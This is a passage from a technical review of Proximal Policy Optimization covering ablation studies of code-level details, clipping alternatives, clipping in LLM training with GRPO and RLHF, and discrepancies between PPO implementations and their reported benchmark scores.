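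The averages also obscure an interaction between the step and the code. On Humanoid, PPO's step scores higher than TRPO's with the plain code (674 against 586) but lower with the optimized code (806 against 1030), and the intervals don't overlap in either case. On Walker2d, the two steps show no clear difference with the plain code, but with the optimized code PPO scores higher than TRPO+, and the intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues write that, with the code fixed, the core algorithm does not seem to have a significant effect on reward on any of the tasks, but their intervals support this only on Hopper.

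Their two summary metrics make the pattern harder to see. They call them "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement", but both are maxima:

AAI = max( |PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO| )

ACLI = max( |PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO| )

On Walker2d these come to 242 and 557, while the averages of the same absolute differences are 149 and 408. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so the algorithmic "improvement" of 224 on Humanoid is the amount by which PPO falls short of TRPO+. (For Hopper the paper prints a code-level figure of 421, but the rows of its table give 423.) Still, the code has the larger effect on all three robots by either calculation.

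### How equal was the code?

Engstrom and colleagues tuned TRPO+ and PPO differently. For PPO, they took the code-level settings from OpenAI's Baselines library and searched over the critic's learning rate, the clip range and the learning-rate schedule. For TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip, they also searched over the code-level optimizations.

On Humanoid, the search for TRPO+ gave a GAE parameter λ of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for PPO and TRPO, a critic learning rate half of PPO's, and gradient clipping at 0.5. PPO's entry for gradient clipping is −1, which presumably means it was off, although gradient clipping is one of the nine optimizations. Some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead over PPO could therefore come from extra tuning. A better-tuned TRPO+ makes the code's share of the gap look larger and the step's share smaller, so the split above is probably somewhat biased against PPO's clipped objective.

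All three tasks also involve walking or hopping robots in one simulator, and the policy networks have two 64-unit layers. The experiment depended on correct code, and the acknowledgements thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in the first implementation of PPO and TRPO.

### PPO without the clip

PPO-NoClip scores higher than PPO-M on every robot, and the difference is clear on Hopper and Humanoid. This is good evidence that the optimizations can matter more than the clip. PPO-NoClip is within the margin of error of full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d it averages 2867 against PPO's 3292, which is 13 percent lower, and the intervals are far apart.

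This deficit remained even though PPO-NoClip's code-level settings were tuned by a search and PPO's were not. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that PPO can reproduce anything PPO-NoClip does, since ε is a free parameter. An equally broad search might therefore have raised PPO's score further. Their claim that PPO-NoClip often matches PPO holds on two of the three robots.

The result still looks odd next to OpenAI's own ablation, in which the average score collapsed without a clip or a penalty. The difference probably lies in the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues kept it fixed when they removed the clip. Engstrom and colleagues searched for a new one, and for PPO-NoClip they ended up with much lower values:

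| Policy learning rate | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| PPO-NoClip | 0.0000725 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| PPO's rate relative to PPO-NoClip's | 5.5 times | 5 times | 7.5 times |

The clip seems to let PPO take larger steps without ruining the policy, and taking small steps seems to mostly replace it. Neither experiment tested this directly, because PPO-NoClip also used a lower λ and differed in several other settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who studied many more configurations, recommended the clipped loss.

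### Large ratios with a small KL divergence

PPO's clip is supposed to keep each new policy close to the old one. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid. Every 25 steps, they recorded the largest probability ratio and the mean KL divergence between successive policies. In both PPO and PPO-M, the largest ratio repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε, but the mean KL divergence stayed small compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. They found the same pattern on trajectories not used for the updates.

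The ratios can leave the clipping range because the clip neither limits the first gradient step on each batch nor brings a ratio back once it is outside.

Large ratios and a small KL divergence are easy to reconcile with a Gaussian policy. Schulman and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.02 after PPO's first update on Hopper. Suppose that an update moves the policy's mean by d = 0.2 standard deviations in every state and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is then d²/2 = 0.02. For an action z standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the move, the ratio is

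ρ = exp(zd − d²/2)

At z = 3 this gives exp(0.58), or about 1.8. A batch of 2048 steps contains about three actions that far out, so a maximum ratio near 2 is normal after a modest update. Nearly a third of the actions would have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The maximum ratio is therefore a very strict test, and a policy can fail it without having moved far on average.

Conversely, a bounded ratio does not guarantee a small KL divergence, as *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out. If two Gaussian policies have the same width, an action halfway between their means has a ratio of 1 however far apart the means are. The paper proposes clipping a sample when the KL divergence in its state exceeds a limit.

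Code-level optimizations also changed the trust region. Although PPO-M and PPO have the same clipped objective, the KL divergence rose during training in PPO-M, while in PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. A falling learning rate would produce such a decline, but Engstrom and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### Replacements for the clip

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built small problems on which standard PPO fails. In one, the agent picks a single number. The reward has a high peak around −0.9 and is only noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy finds the peak within a few iterations and narrows around it, but after about ten iterations it drifts away and the reward drops.

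Hsu and colleagues trace this to the combination of clipping and a Gaussian policy. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the policy's mean is (a − μ)/σ². For an action two standard deviations from the mean, this equals 2/σ, so it grows 20-fold when σ shrinks from 1 to 0.05. One unusual action can then move the policy off the peak in a single step. The clip does not limit that step or provide a gradient back toward the old policy, whereas a KL penalty provides one that gets stronger as the policy moves away.

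Another of their problems has 100 separate actions. About half give no reward, half give around 0.5, and a single one gives 1. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in around half of the runs. It raises their probability in every iteration that doesn't sample the best action, so the best action becomes harder and harder to find. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100 reduced the failures to 15 percent of runs, while PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20. With 1000 actions, PPO with the penalty found the best action in about 30 percent of runs and clipped PPO in less than 10 percent. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so they would not reveal this failure.

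These are toy examples, but Hsu and colleagues also ran the standard robot tasks. They replaced the Gaussian policy with a Beta distribution, which covers only a bounded interval and can start out almost flat. With this policy, the KL penalty matched or beat clipping on most tasks, and PPO's reward on Humanoid doubled. They conclude that clipping has an advantage over a KL penalty only on the MuJoCo tasks with Gaussian policies. That is limited support for a default setting, although their evidence against clipping elsewhere comes from problems they designed to expose its weaknesses. They also found that a constant reward scale could replace the running one without hurting performance.

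In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022), the ratios moved much further than in the Gaussian example above. On Ant, a four-legged robot, PPO did best with a clip range of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell to zero. Even with these settings, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and the range widened with more passes over each batch.

Sun and colleagues removed the clip and controlled the number of passes instead. After each pass, their algorithm averages |ρ − 1| over the samples and moves on to new data once the average exceeds 0.25. Over five runs per task, it beat both PPO and TRPO by a wide margin on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. Clipped PPO also improved on Ant, HalfCheetah and the two humanoid tasks when they stopped its passes early based on an estimated KL divergence.

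The paper's title is right about ratio clipping, but it doesn't hold for limits on policy updates in general. PPO-NoClip takes small steps, Hsu and colleagues use a penalty, and Sun and colleagues stop early. OpenAI's ablation removed the clip and put nothing in its place, and on HalfCheetah those runs ended up worse than a random policy.

### How often the clip acts in RLHF

A pretrained language model already gives most of the probability to a few plausible tokens at each step. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes destructive updates much less likely than in robot control, and that most of PPO's components are therefore unnecessary in RLHF. They trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters to summarize posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations.

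"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) reports that PPO's clip acted less than 5 percent of the time in the average batch, across all combinations of language model and dataset. Turning off both this clip and value clipping did not hurt learning and, if anything, slightly improved it. Ahmadian et al. then removed the probability ratio as well and set λ to 1, which reduces PPO to a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline.

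They also compared the finished models. The figures are the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |

The 20-point gap on Llama is probably not a fair measure of how much clipping hurts performance, because the PPO baseline may have been badly tuned. On the dialogue task, the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient. The direct comparison of otherwise similar runs with and without clipping is better evidence, and the effect there was small.

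A low clipping rate means that the policy changes little between batches. How much it changes depends on the training setup as well as the pretrained starting point, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not test reusing each batch for many updates. Since 2024, much of the work has moved from human preferences to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Generating long solutions takes far more time than computing gradients, so programmers have a reason to make more updates with each batch.

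### One update per batch, or several

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated two jobs that the ratio does in PPO and GRPO. For a single token, the gradient is

(1 if unclipped, 0 if clipped) × Â × ρ × ∇ log π

The factor ρ corrects for the token having been generated by an older policy, and the on-off factor is the clip. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained with GRPO, using two updates per batch, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Removing the correction had almost no effect over 300 steps, but removing the clip made training unstable.

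By contrast, Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, stayed stable without the clip for all 300 steps of the same test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates, which also seem to be why PPO-NoClip could do without the clip on the robots.

With only one update per batch, the data always come from the current policy, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed within 800 steps, even though this is in theory the safest way to train. It remained stable with two updates per batch. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

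Their remedy is to skip any response whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86. They do this because shifting a token's probability p by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), which is 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. An ordinary clip cannot prevent an increase at p = 0.99, because the probability can grow by only 1 percent before it reaches 1, too little to trigger the clip. With this filter, training with one update per batch stayed stable, whereas discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps.

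The Qwen team at Alibaba reached a different conclusion about single updates. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), they used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on a 30-billion-parameter model. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with a correction ratio was the most stable method and did not need clipping.

The meaning of the correction may explain part of the disagreement. Language-model training usually involves one program that writes the responses quickly and another that computes the gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are identical. Zheng and colleagues write the full ratio as a product:

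π / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π / π_old)

μ_old is the probability from the writing program, and the other two probabilities come from the training program. With one update per batch, the last factor is 1, but π_old / μ_old still corrects for the mismatch between the two programs. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO recomputed the old probabilities in the training program, which leaves the mismatch uncorrected. Like Dr. GRPO, Zheng and colleagues also subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, and the two teams also used different models and tasks.

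When Zheng and colleagues split each batch into several updates, they did need the clip for stable training, along with a second measure called Routing Replay. Their mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of the network. An update can change which part a token goes through, and the token's probability may then jump for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Routing Replay addresses this by making the model reuse the routes from when it generated the response.

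### Stale data

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a small, easily interpreted test of training on stale data. Hou used GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. The model trained on each batch of 256 responses eight at a time, so it had changed 31 times before it reached the last eight. The table gives the final accuracy in percent for two seeds. A run that always trained on fresh data reached 52.6%.

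| Treatment of stale data | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the staleness | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Multiply by the ratio, no clip | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Multiply by the ratio, clip at ε = 0.2 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Clip one ratio for the whole response (GSPO) | 52.3 | 53.1 |

Both clipped methods matched the run on fresh data, and the unclipped ones lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. Without a clip, the correction ratio did not help, and on one seed it did worse than ignoring the staleness. A few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the gradient when nothing is clipped. There were only two seeds, but the gap between clipped and unclipped runs was much larger than the difference between seeds. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, removing the clip lowered accuracy but did not cause a collapse within the 80 batches of training.

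Clipping causes its own problems as the data get older, because it discards the gradient from more tokens. In experiments with GRPO, *BAPO* (2025) found that staler data led to more clipping, a faster loss of randomness in the policy and less stable training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested an extreme case, with a staleness setting of 1024. Widening the allowed range for the probability ratio from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 kept the clipping rate low and restored fast learning early on, so the old responses still contained useful information. But the run collapsed partway through training. The paper attributes the collapse to updates that lower the probability of responses the current policy would hardly ever write.

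A fixed ε therefore cannot suit every degree of staleness. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) makes this argument and measures the staleness of each batch by its effective sample size, (Σρ)² / (n Σρ²) for n tokens. The measure equals 1 when all the ratios are the same. If 99 tokens out of 100 have a ratio of 1 and the last has a ratio of 20, it drops to 0.28, so the batch is worth about as much as 28 fresh tokens.

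## An ablation study of 250,000 agents

Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test four code-level optimizations in every combination. Andrychowicz and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted to study more than 50 choices. Even with only two settings per choice, that gives about 10¹⁵ combinations, so they sampled combinations at random and trained more than 250,000 agents. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021 under a new title, *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*

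### Random sampling around a working configuration

The team collected design choices from earlier papers and public code, then wrote a single program with a setting for each one. When every setting matched OpenAI's Baselines, the program scored about as well as the PPO paper had reported.

Hardly any agents learned when all the settings were sampled at random. A single bad value, such as a learning rate ten times too high, can ruin a run. If each of 50 choices had a 5 percent chance of a ruinous value, only about 8 percent of configurations would have none.

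The team divided the choices into eight groups: policy losses, network architecture, normalization and clipping, advantage estimation, training setup, handling of time steps, optimizers, and regularization. In each experiment they randomized the choices in one group and left everything else at a base configuration, which was close to the Baselines settings for PPO but ran 256 copies of the simulator in parallel. For each group, they sampled 2,000 or 4,000 configurations on each of five MuJoCo robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and trained each configuration with three seeds.

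### Why changing one choice at a time misleads

Every group also included the learning rate, because the best value for many other settings depends on it. For example, the base configuration makes ten passes over 2048 steps of experience in minibatches of 64, which gives 320 updates, while minibatches of 256 give only 80. Adam's step size is roughly independent of the gradient's scale, so at the same learning rate, the policy moves much less per batch with the larger minibatches. A researcher who varied only the minibatch size might conclude that large minibatches slow learning, when a higher learning rate would have compensated for the fewer updates.

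Researchers know this dependence well from other kinds of training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a linear scaling rule from pretraining that ties the learning rate to the batch size. It also cites large sweeps in which the best learning rate rises with the batch size and then levels off. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied both and found no sign that minibatches of up to 256 hurt learning.

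### The 95th percentile and the top 5 percent

The team tested each agent every 100,000 steps over 100 episodes and scored it by averaging the results over all of training. This score favors fast learning and is lower than the final rewards in Engstrom and colleagues' tables. A configuration's score is the median across its three seeds.

The team then scored each value of a choice by the 95th percentile of performance among the configurations that used it, to estimate how well it performs when the other settings are good. An average would mostly reflect the broken configurations, and the single best one may just be lucky. In the normalization experiment, for example, about 1,000 of the 2,000 configurations per robot normalized observations, and the reported score for that value is roughly that of the 50th best. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about the 37th best to the 64th. The best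 of 20 random draws falls, on average, at about the 95th percentile, so the score estimates the best result a researcher could expect from trying 20 random configurations with that value.

The second measure uses only the top 5 percent of configurations, or 100 per robot in this experiment. If observation normalization made no difference, about half of them would use it. A much larger share shows that the choice matters.

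Three seeds per configuration would be far too few to compare two configurations on HalfCheetah. But the estimate for each choice uses hundreds of configurations, so much of the noise from individual seeds averages out.

### Choices with large effects

**Observation normalization** was crucial on every robot except Hopper. For each number in the observation, the program tracks the mean and standard deviation over all steps so far. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, with a floor of 10⁻⁶ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a joint velocity varies by 10 units and a joint angle by 0.1. Without normalization, the velocity dominates the first layer and can push its tanh units into the flat part of their curve, where the gradient almost vanishes. After normalization, both inputs vary by about 1.

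Engstrom and colleagues left observation normalization out of their ablation. Gronauer, Gottwald and Diepold (2021), in *The Successful Ingredients of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested it in a different simulator, PyBullet, by randomly switching seven code-level details on and off over 256 runs per task. Normalizing each batch of observations raised scores by 34.3 percent on average. The only task that did not benefit was Reacher, a robot-arm task whose observations are already small numbers.

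In a larger study, by contrast, observation normalization had a negligible effect on performance after tuning. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) reports 4.3 million runs of PPO on robots in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. The networks were four times as wide as those in the base configuration above, and Brax simulates the robots differently. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the smaller effect, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the simulator or the network, even when the robots have the same names.

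The Google team called the effect of **the initial action distribution** their most surprising finding. The robots accept actions between −1 and 1. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer centers the first actions near zero, whatever the robot observes, and this alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. The initial standard deviation of the actions also mattered a lot. The best value was 0.5 on every robot except Hopper, which did better with higher values. About 32 percent of sampled actions fall outside the allowed range at the base setting of 1.0, compared with fewer than 5 percent at 0.5. The program clips these actions to the nearest limit. Squashing actions into the range with a tanh function improved HalfCheetah by 30 percent, perhaps mostly because it makes the early actions smaller.

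**Value normalization** had a strong effect, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the robot. The program shifts and rescales returns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, trains the critic to predict them, and converts the predictions back before computing advantages. Normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it significantly hurt Walker2d. The authors suspect that it changes how fast the critic learns.

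Engstrom and colleagues had found that reward scaling, a related operation, helped on Walker2d. Their critic also used value clipping with a fixed limit, so the size of the returns determines how restrictive the clipping is. Andrychowicz and colleagues turned value clipping off in the normalization experiment, and they think this difference might explain the disagreement.

**The discount factor** γ needs tuning for each task, although 0.99 worked reasonably well on all five. The team tried values from 0.95 to 0.999. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so these values correspond to looking 20 to 1,000 steps ahead, and 1,000 steps is a full episode. The team scored agents on undiscounted returns and treated γ as a setting of the algorithm that makes learning easier.

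Performance also depended heavily on the learning rate and on making several passes over each batch. A learning rate of 0.0003 was a safe default. The best policy width varied between robots, but a wide critic never hurt performance. On HalfCheetah, the best results came from 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. This fits Henderson and colleagues' finding that PPO collapsed on the same robot with a large policy network.

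### Recomputing stale advantages

Advantage estimates depend on the critic, which changes with every update. OpenAI's code computes advantages once per batch and reuses them for all ten passes, so the later passes rely on estimates from an outdated critic.

With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a critic that predicts 5 for both the current state and the next, the one-step error in GAE is δ = 1 + 4.95 − 5 = 0.95. If the critic predicts 5.8 for the first state and 5.2 for the second after one pass, the same step gives δ = 1 + 5.15 − 5.8, or about 0.35. Using the old δ would still credit the action with the full 0.95, although the critic's new predictions account for most of it.

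Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed recomputing the advantages at the start of each pass. GAE adds up consecutive errors, so the program must recompute the advantages on unbroken stretches of experience and then shuffle the individual steps into minibatches as before. This method performed best of the four they compared for forming minibatches. They repeated the comparison while varying only the minibatch method, the number of simulators and the learning rate, which narrowed the confidence intervals. They concluded that stale advantages can hurt performance and that recomputing them at least partly solves the problem.

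Recomputing the advantages on each pass requires only an extra evaluation of a small critic. GRPO has no critic, so a response's advantage stays the same however many passes the program makes. In RLHF with PPO, advantages still become outdated when a program reuses a batch.

### Choices with small effects

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Advantage normalization per minibatch | Little difference |
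| Gradient clipping | Small gain, with almost no difference between thresholds |
| Clipping normalized observations | Little evidence of a benefit |
| Adam or RMSprop as optimizer | No consistent winner |
| Learning rate that falls to zero | Small gains on four robots, except for 15 percent on Ant |
| Entropy bonus or KL penalty | Helped only on HalfCheetah |
| Treating a time limit as an interruption | No difference with a limit of 1,000 steps |
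| Value clipping | Hurt at every threshold |
| Huber loss for the critic, which penalizes large errors less | Worse than squared error on every robot |

The first two rows conflict with later work. In Gronauer and colleagues' PyBullet tests, both advantage normalization and gradient clipping lowered scores on average. They report that advantage normalization helped only when they did not also scale the rewards.

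Adkins and colleagues, who did not scale rewards, found that every form of advantage normalization they tried raised PPO's tuned scores. They also always included an entropy bonus, so rescaling the advantages changed the balance between reward and randomness. The Google team saw little effect from advantage normalization, possibly because their base configuration has no entropy bonus and Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall scale.

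Adkins and colleagues also measured whether one configuration works well on every task, which the 95th percentile for a single robot does not measure. They define sensitivity as the average score with separate tuning for each task minus the best average score with one configuration for all tasks. For example, configuration A might score 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, B 0.3 and 0.9, and C 0.7 on both. Separate tuning then averages 0.95 and the best single configuration, C, averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

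By this measure, advantage normalization improved PPO's score but also made it more sensitive. The ordinary per-minibatch version raised the score more than the sensitivity, while two versions that divide by a range of recent returns raised the sensitivity more than the score. A detail can therefore look like an improvement when the algorithm is well tuned for a benchmark and still make it harder to use on a new task.

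### Six policy losses

Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared PPO's clipped objective with five other ways to update the policy. Two were the plain policy gradient and V-trace, which multiplies that gradient by a capped probability ratio. The other three train the policy to imitate its better actions. AWR weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, V-MPO uses similar weights on the better half of the batch, and RPA gives equal weight to every action with a positive advantage.

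PPO had the best 95th-percentile score on four robots and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The authors sampled settings at random, which favors a loss that works with almost any settings, so they also compared the losses with each one's main setting fixed at its best value. PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid and was among the best on the other three. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worse on all five. The authors attribute this to repeated passes over the same data, which move the policy away from the one that collected the data, and conclude that limiting this movement is crucial for learning from few samples.

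This result can be reconciled with Engstrom and colleagues' claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. They compared PPO with TRPO, which also limits each update and was not among the six losses tested here. Having some limit may matter even if PPO's and TRPO's limits work about equally well.

PPO-NoClip is harder to reconcile with the Google team's results, because it matched PPO on two of three robots without any explicit limit. But its learning rates were all below 0.0001, and the Google team's comparison included only one rate that low (0.00003), so they barely sampled the range where an unclipped objective works well. Their score also averages rewards over all of training, which penalizes slow learning, while Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards.

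Gronauer and colleagues implemented TRPO, PPO and a plain objective with a probability ratio in one program. PPO with GAE had the highest score on three of eight tasks, more than any other combination. The plain objective was only slightly worse when it used GAE or a similar estimator, and better advantage estimates improved performance more than limits on the update did. With normalized observations, a falling learning rate, GAE and, for the walking robots, scaled rewards, the plain objective performed about as well as the Baselines versions of TRPO and PPO. The researchers averaged only four seeds per configuration and picked the best configuration, so the results are weak evidence for small differences. They agree with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that PPO's clip is not essential for good scores.

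The ranking of losses may also not hold for language models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that CISPO, which has the same form as V-trace's loss, was clearly better than a PPO-style clip for training a model on mathematics.

### Interactions between groups

The experiments randomize one group at a time, so they cannot show how a choice in one group interacts with a choice in another, apart from the learning rate. The 95th percentiles over all configurations in each group suggest that this matters:

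| Group | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy losses | 1727 | 1080 | 1297 | 1630 | 565 |
| Network architecture | 2494 | 2120 | 1349 | 2382 | 637 |
| Normalization and clipping | 2287 | 1716 | 1662 | 2165 | 1564 |
| Advantage estimation | 2114 | 1535 | 1777 | 2374 | 1185 |
| Training setup | 2484 | 1673 | 1853 | 2655 | 1431 |
| Time steps | 1654 | 1235 | 1675 | 2158 | 810 |
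| Optimizers | 2388 | 1124 | 1728 | 2726 | 797 |
| Regularization | 2600 | 1870 | 1707 | 2832 | 814 |

On Walker2d, three of the eight experiment groups scored far above the other five. The base configuration includes value normalization, which hurts performance on this robot, and only the normalization group tried turning it off. The advantage and training-setup groups tried fewer than 256 parallel simulators, and using many simulators sharply reduced performance on some robots. Every Walker2d agent in the other five groups trained with both value normalization and 256 simulators, so those groups' conclusions about, say, the best network for Walker2d might change under a better base configuration.

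The number of simulators also affects the advice on GAE. When 256 simulators share a batch of 2048 steps, each contributes only eight consecutive steps, and the critic's prediction replaces the rewards after that. The team recommends λ = 0.9 but tested it on stretches of 8 to 32 steps. The PPO paper used stretches of up to 2048 steps, where λ has much more influence.

The base configuration also gives PPO an advantage in the comparison of losses because it was taken from PPO, so the other five losses were tested with settings chosen for PPO. The study points out that the original PPO paper did not include Ant or Humanoid, so nobody had tuned the settings for those robots, and PPO's lead there is harder to dismiss.

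All five tasks involve simulated robots that run or hop, trained for at most two million steps. The results therefore offer little guidance for Atari, where observations are images and actions are button presses. The paper is unusually detailed but still leaves some ambiguity about its code, because its table of default settings lists the policy and critic as one shared network while also giving a separate width for each.

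### Counterparts in a language model

Several of the choices with large effects do not apply to RLHF. A language model looks up its input tokens in a table of learned vectors, so it has no raw sensor readings to normalize. Its policy gives each token a probability directly and has no standard deviation to set. The closest equivalent is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The initial action distribution comes from pretraining, so shrinking the last layer's weights would destroy what the model has learned. Frame skip, which repeats each action for several steps and helped on two of the five robots, would make the model output each token several times in a row.

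RLHF code has a discount factor but almost always sets it to 1. Value normalization applies only to methods with a critic. The learning rate, batch size and number of passes carry over directly, but finding their best values requires new experiments.

Language-model experiments take too much computing time for a study on this scale. Adkins and colleagues' 4.3 million runs took about 4.5 years on a single V100 GPU, or 33 seconds per run. At the low end for language models, *How Much, Then Where* (2026) reports 144 training jobs, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter model, at about 48 hours each on one A100 GPU. At 48 hours each, 250,000 runs would take 12 million GPU-hours, or nearly 1,400 years on one GPU. Khatri and colleagues used at least 3,500 GPU-hours for each of their first ablation runs. At that rate, 250,000 runs would take at least 875 million GPU-hours.

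Their study used a little over 400,000 hours in total. For the final tests, they fixed a recipe and replaced one component at a time, using 16,000 hours per run. This design can show whether a component helps within that recipe, but not whether a change looks harmful only because the learning rate stayed the same, as in the minibatch example above.

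## Thirty-seven implementation details and the disagreement among PPO codebases

Engstrom et al. and Andrychowicz et al. both took OpenAI's Baselines library as the reference version of PPO, but its PPO code changed over the years, and its scores changed as a result. Huang, Dossa et al. went through the library's revision history and listed what a programmer has to copy to get the same results in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022).

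### Three versions of the official code

OpenAI released its first PPO implementation in July 2017. In November, the library's maintainers added a rewritten version, ppo2, and renamed the old one ppo1. ppo2 processes observations from several copies of the environment in one batch, which makes better use of a GPU. The maintainers benchmarked ppo2 in 2018 and last changed the library in January 2020.

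On Breakout, an Atari game about knocking out bricks with a ball, PPO scored 274.8 in the 2017 paper, 114.26 in the 2018 benchmark of ppo2, and about 409, with a spread of 31, when Huang and colleagues ran the final version with three seeds. The corresponding scores on Pong were 20.7, 13.7 and 20.6. Scores on the robots changed much less (about 2250, 2316 and 2449 on Hopper), so researchers who worked only with robots had little reason to notice the differences.

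Nobody has isolated the revisions responsible. One known difference is that the final program makes four passes over each Atari batch, while the paper specifies three. ppo2 also sets the number of parallel games to the number of processors in the computer, so two people could run the same code with the same settings and get different batch sizes. At 128 steps per game, a machine with 8 processors trains on batches of 1,024 steps, and a machine with 32 trains on batches of 4,096. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of games at eight, as in the paper, and treated the January 2020 version as the official one because it does well on both Atari and the robots.

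### Reported scores across libraries

Huang and colleagues also collected the best PPO scores that popular libraries had published. The table shows some of them, with steps in millions.

| Program | Breakout | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Steps (Atari / robots) | Seeds (Atari / robots) | Robot task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines, 2017 paper | 274.8 | ~2250 | ~1750 | 10 / 1 | 3 / 3 | v1 |
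| Baselines ppo2, 2018 | 114.3 | 2316 | 1669 | 10 / not given | not given | v2 |
| Baselines ppo2, 2020 | 409 ± 31 | 2449 ± 596 | 2149 ± 1166 | not given | 3 / 3 | v2 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 398 ± 33 | 2410 ± 10 | 5819 ± 664 | 10 / 1 | 1 / 1 | v3 |
| CleanRL | ~402 | ~2685 | ~1683 | 10 / 2 | 2 / 2 | v2 |
| Tianshou | ~400 | 3128 ± 413 | 7337 ± 1508 | 10 / 3 | 1 / 10 | v3 |
| RLlib | 201 | – | 9664 | 25 / 44 | 1 / 1 | v2 |
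| Spinning Up | – | ~2500 | ~3000 | – / 3 | – / 10 | v3 |

The original table lists Tianshou's 7337 under Hopper and 3128 under Walker2d, almost certainly because someone shifted the columns. Tianshou's *Benchmark* gives 5784 for HalfCheetah, 2609 for Hopper and 3589 for Walker2d after one million steps, so the figures above follow that order.

RLlib has the highest score on HalfCheetah, but it trained for 44 million steps, while Stable-Baselines3 trained for one million. The Stable-Baselines3 figures come from a single seed, so the ±10 spread on Hopper does not measure variation between training runs. Tianshou reports the best average return reached at any time during training, whereas the 2018 Baselines figures are averages at the end of training. According to Tianshou's page, this comparison is unfair and the table should not be used to decide which program is better. The page also gives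 Tianshou's Breakout score as 283 ± 74 over ten seeds, well below the 400 Tianshou reported from one seed.

Atari environments also differ by version. According to SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, the newer v5 games are significantly harder than the older ones because they use sticky actions. With probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. This keeps an agent from scoring well by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, which is possible in the older, fully predictable games.

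Still, the libraries that closely follow the final ppo2 all score about 400 on Breakout. Huang and colleagues suggest using this score as a quick test of any PPO program found online. The test checks for agreement with the 2020 code, and the program behind the original PPO paper would fail it.

### What the catalog contains

| Category | Details |
|---|---|
| Core (13) | Parallel environments with fixed-length segments; orthogonal initialization; Adam's epsilon; learning-rate annealing; GAE; shuffled minibatches; advantage normalization; ratio clipping; value clipping; combined loss with entropy bonus; gradient clipping; debugging measurements; shared or separate networks |
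| Atari (9) | Random idle start; frame skipping; life loss as episode end; pressing "fire" after a reset; smaller gray images; rewards cut to their sign; stacking recent frames; one shared image network; pixel values scaled to 0–1 |
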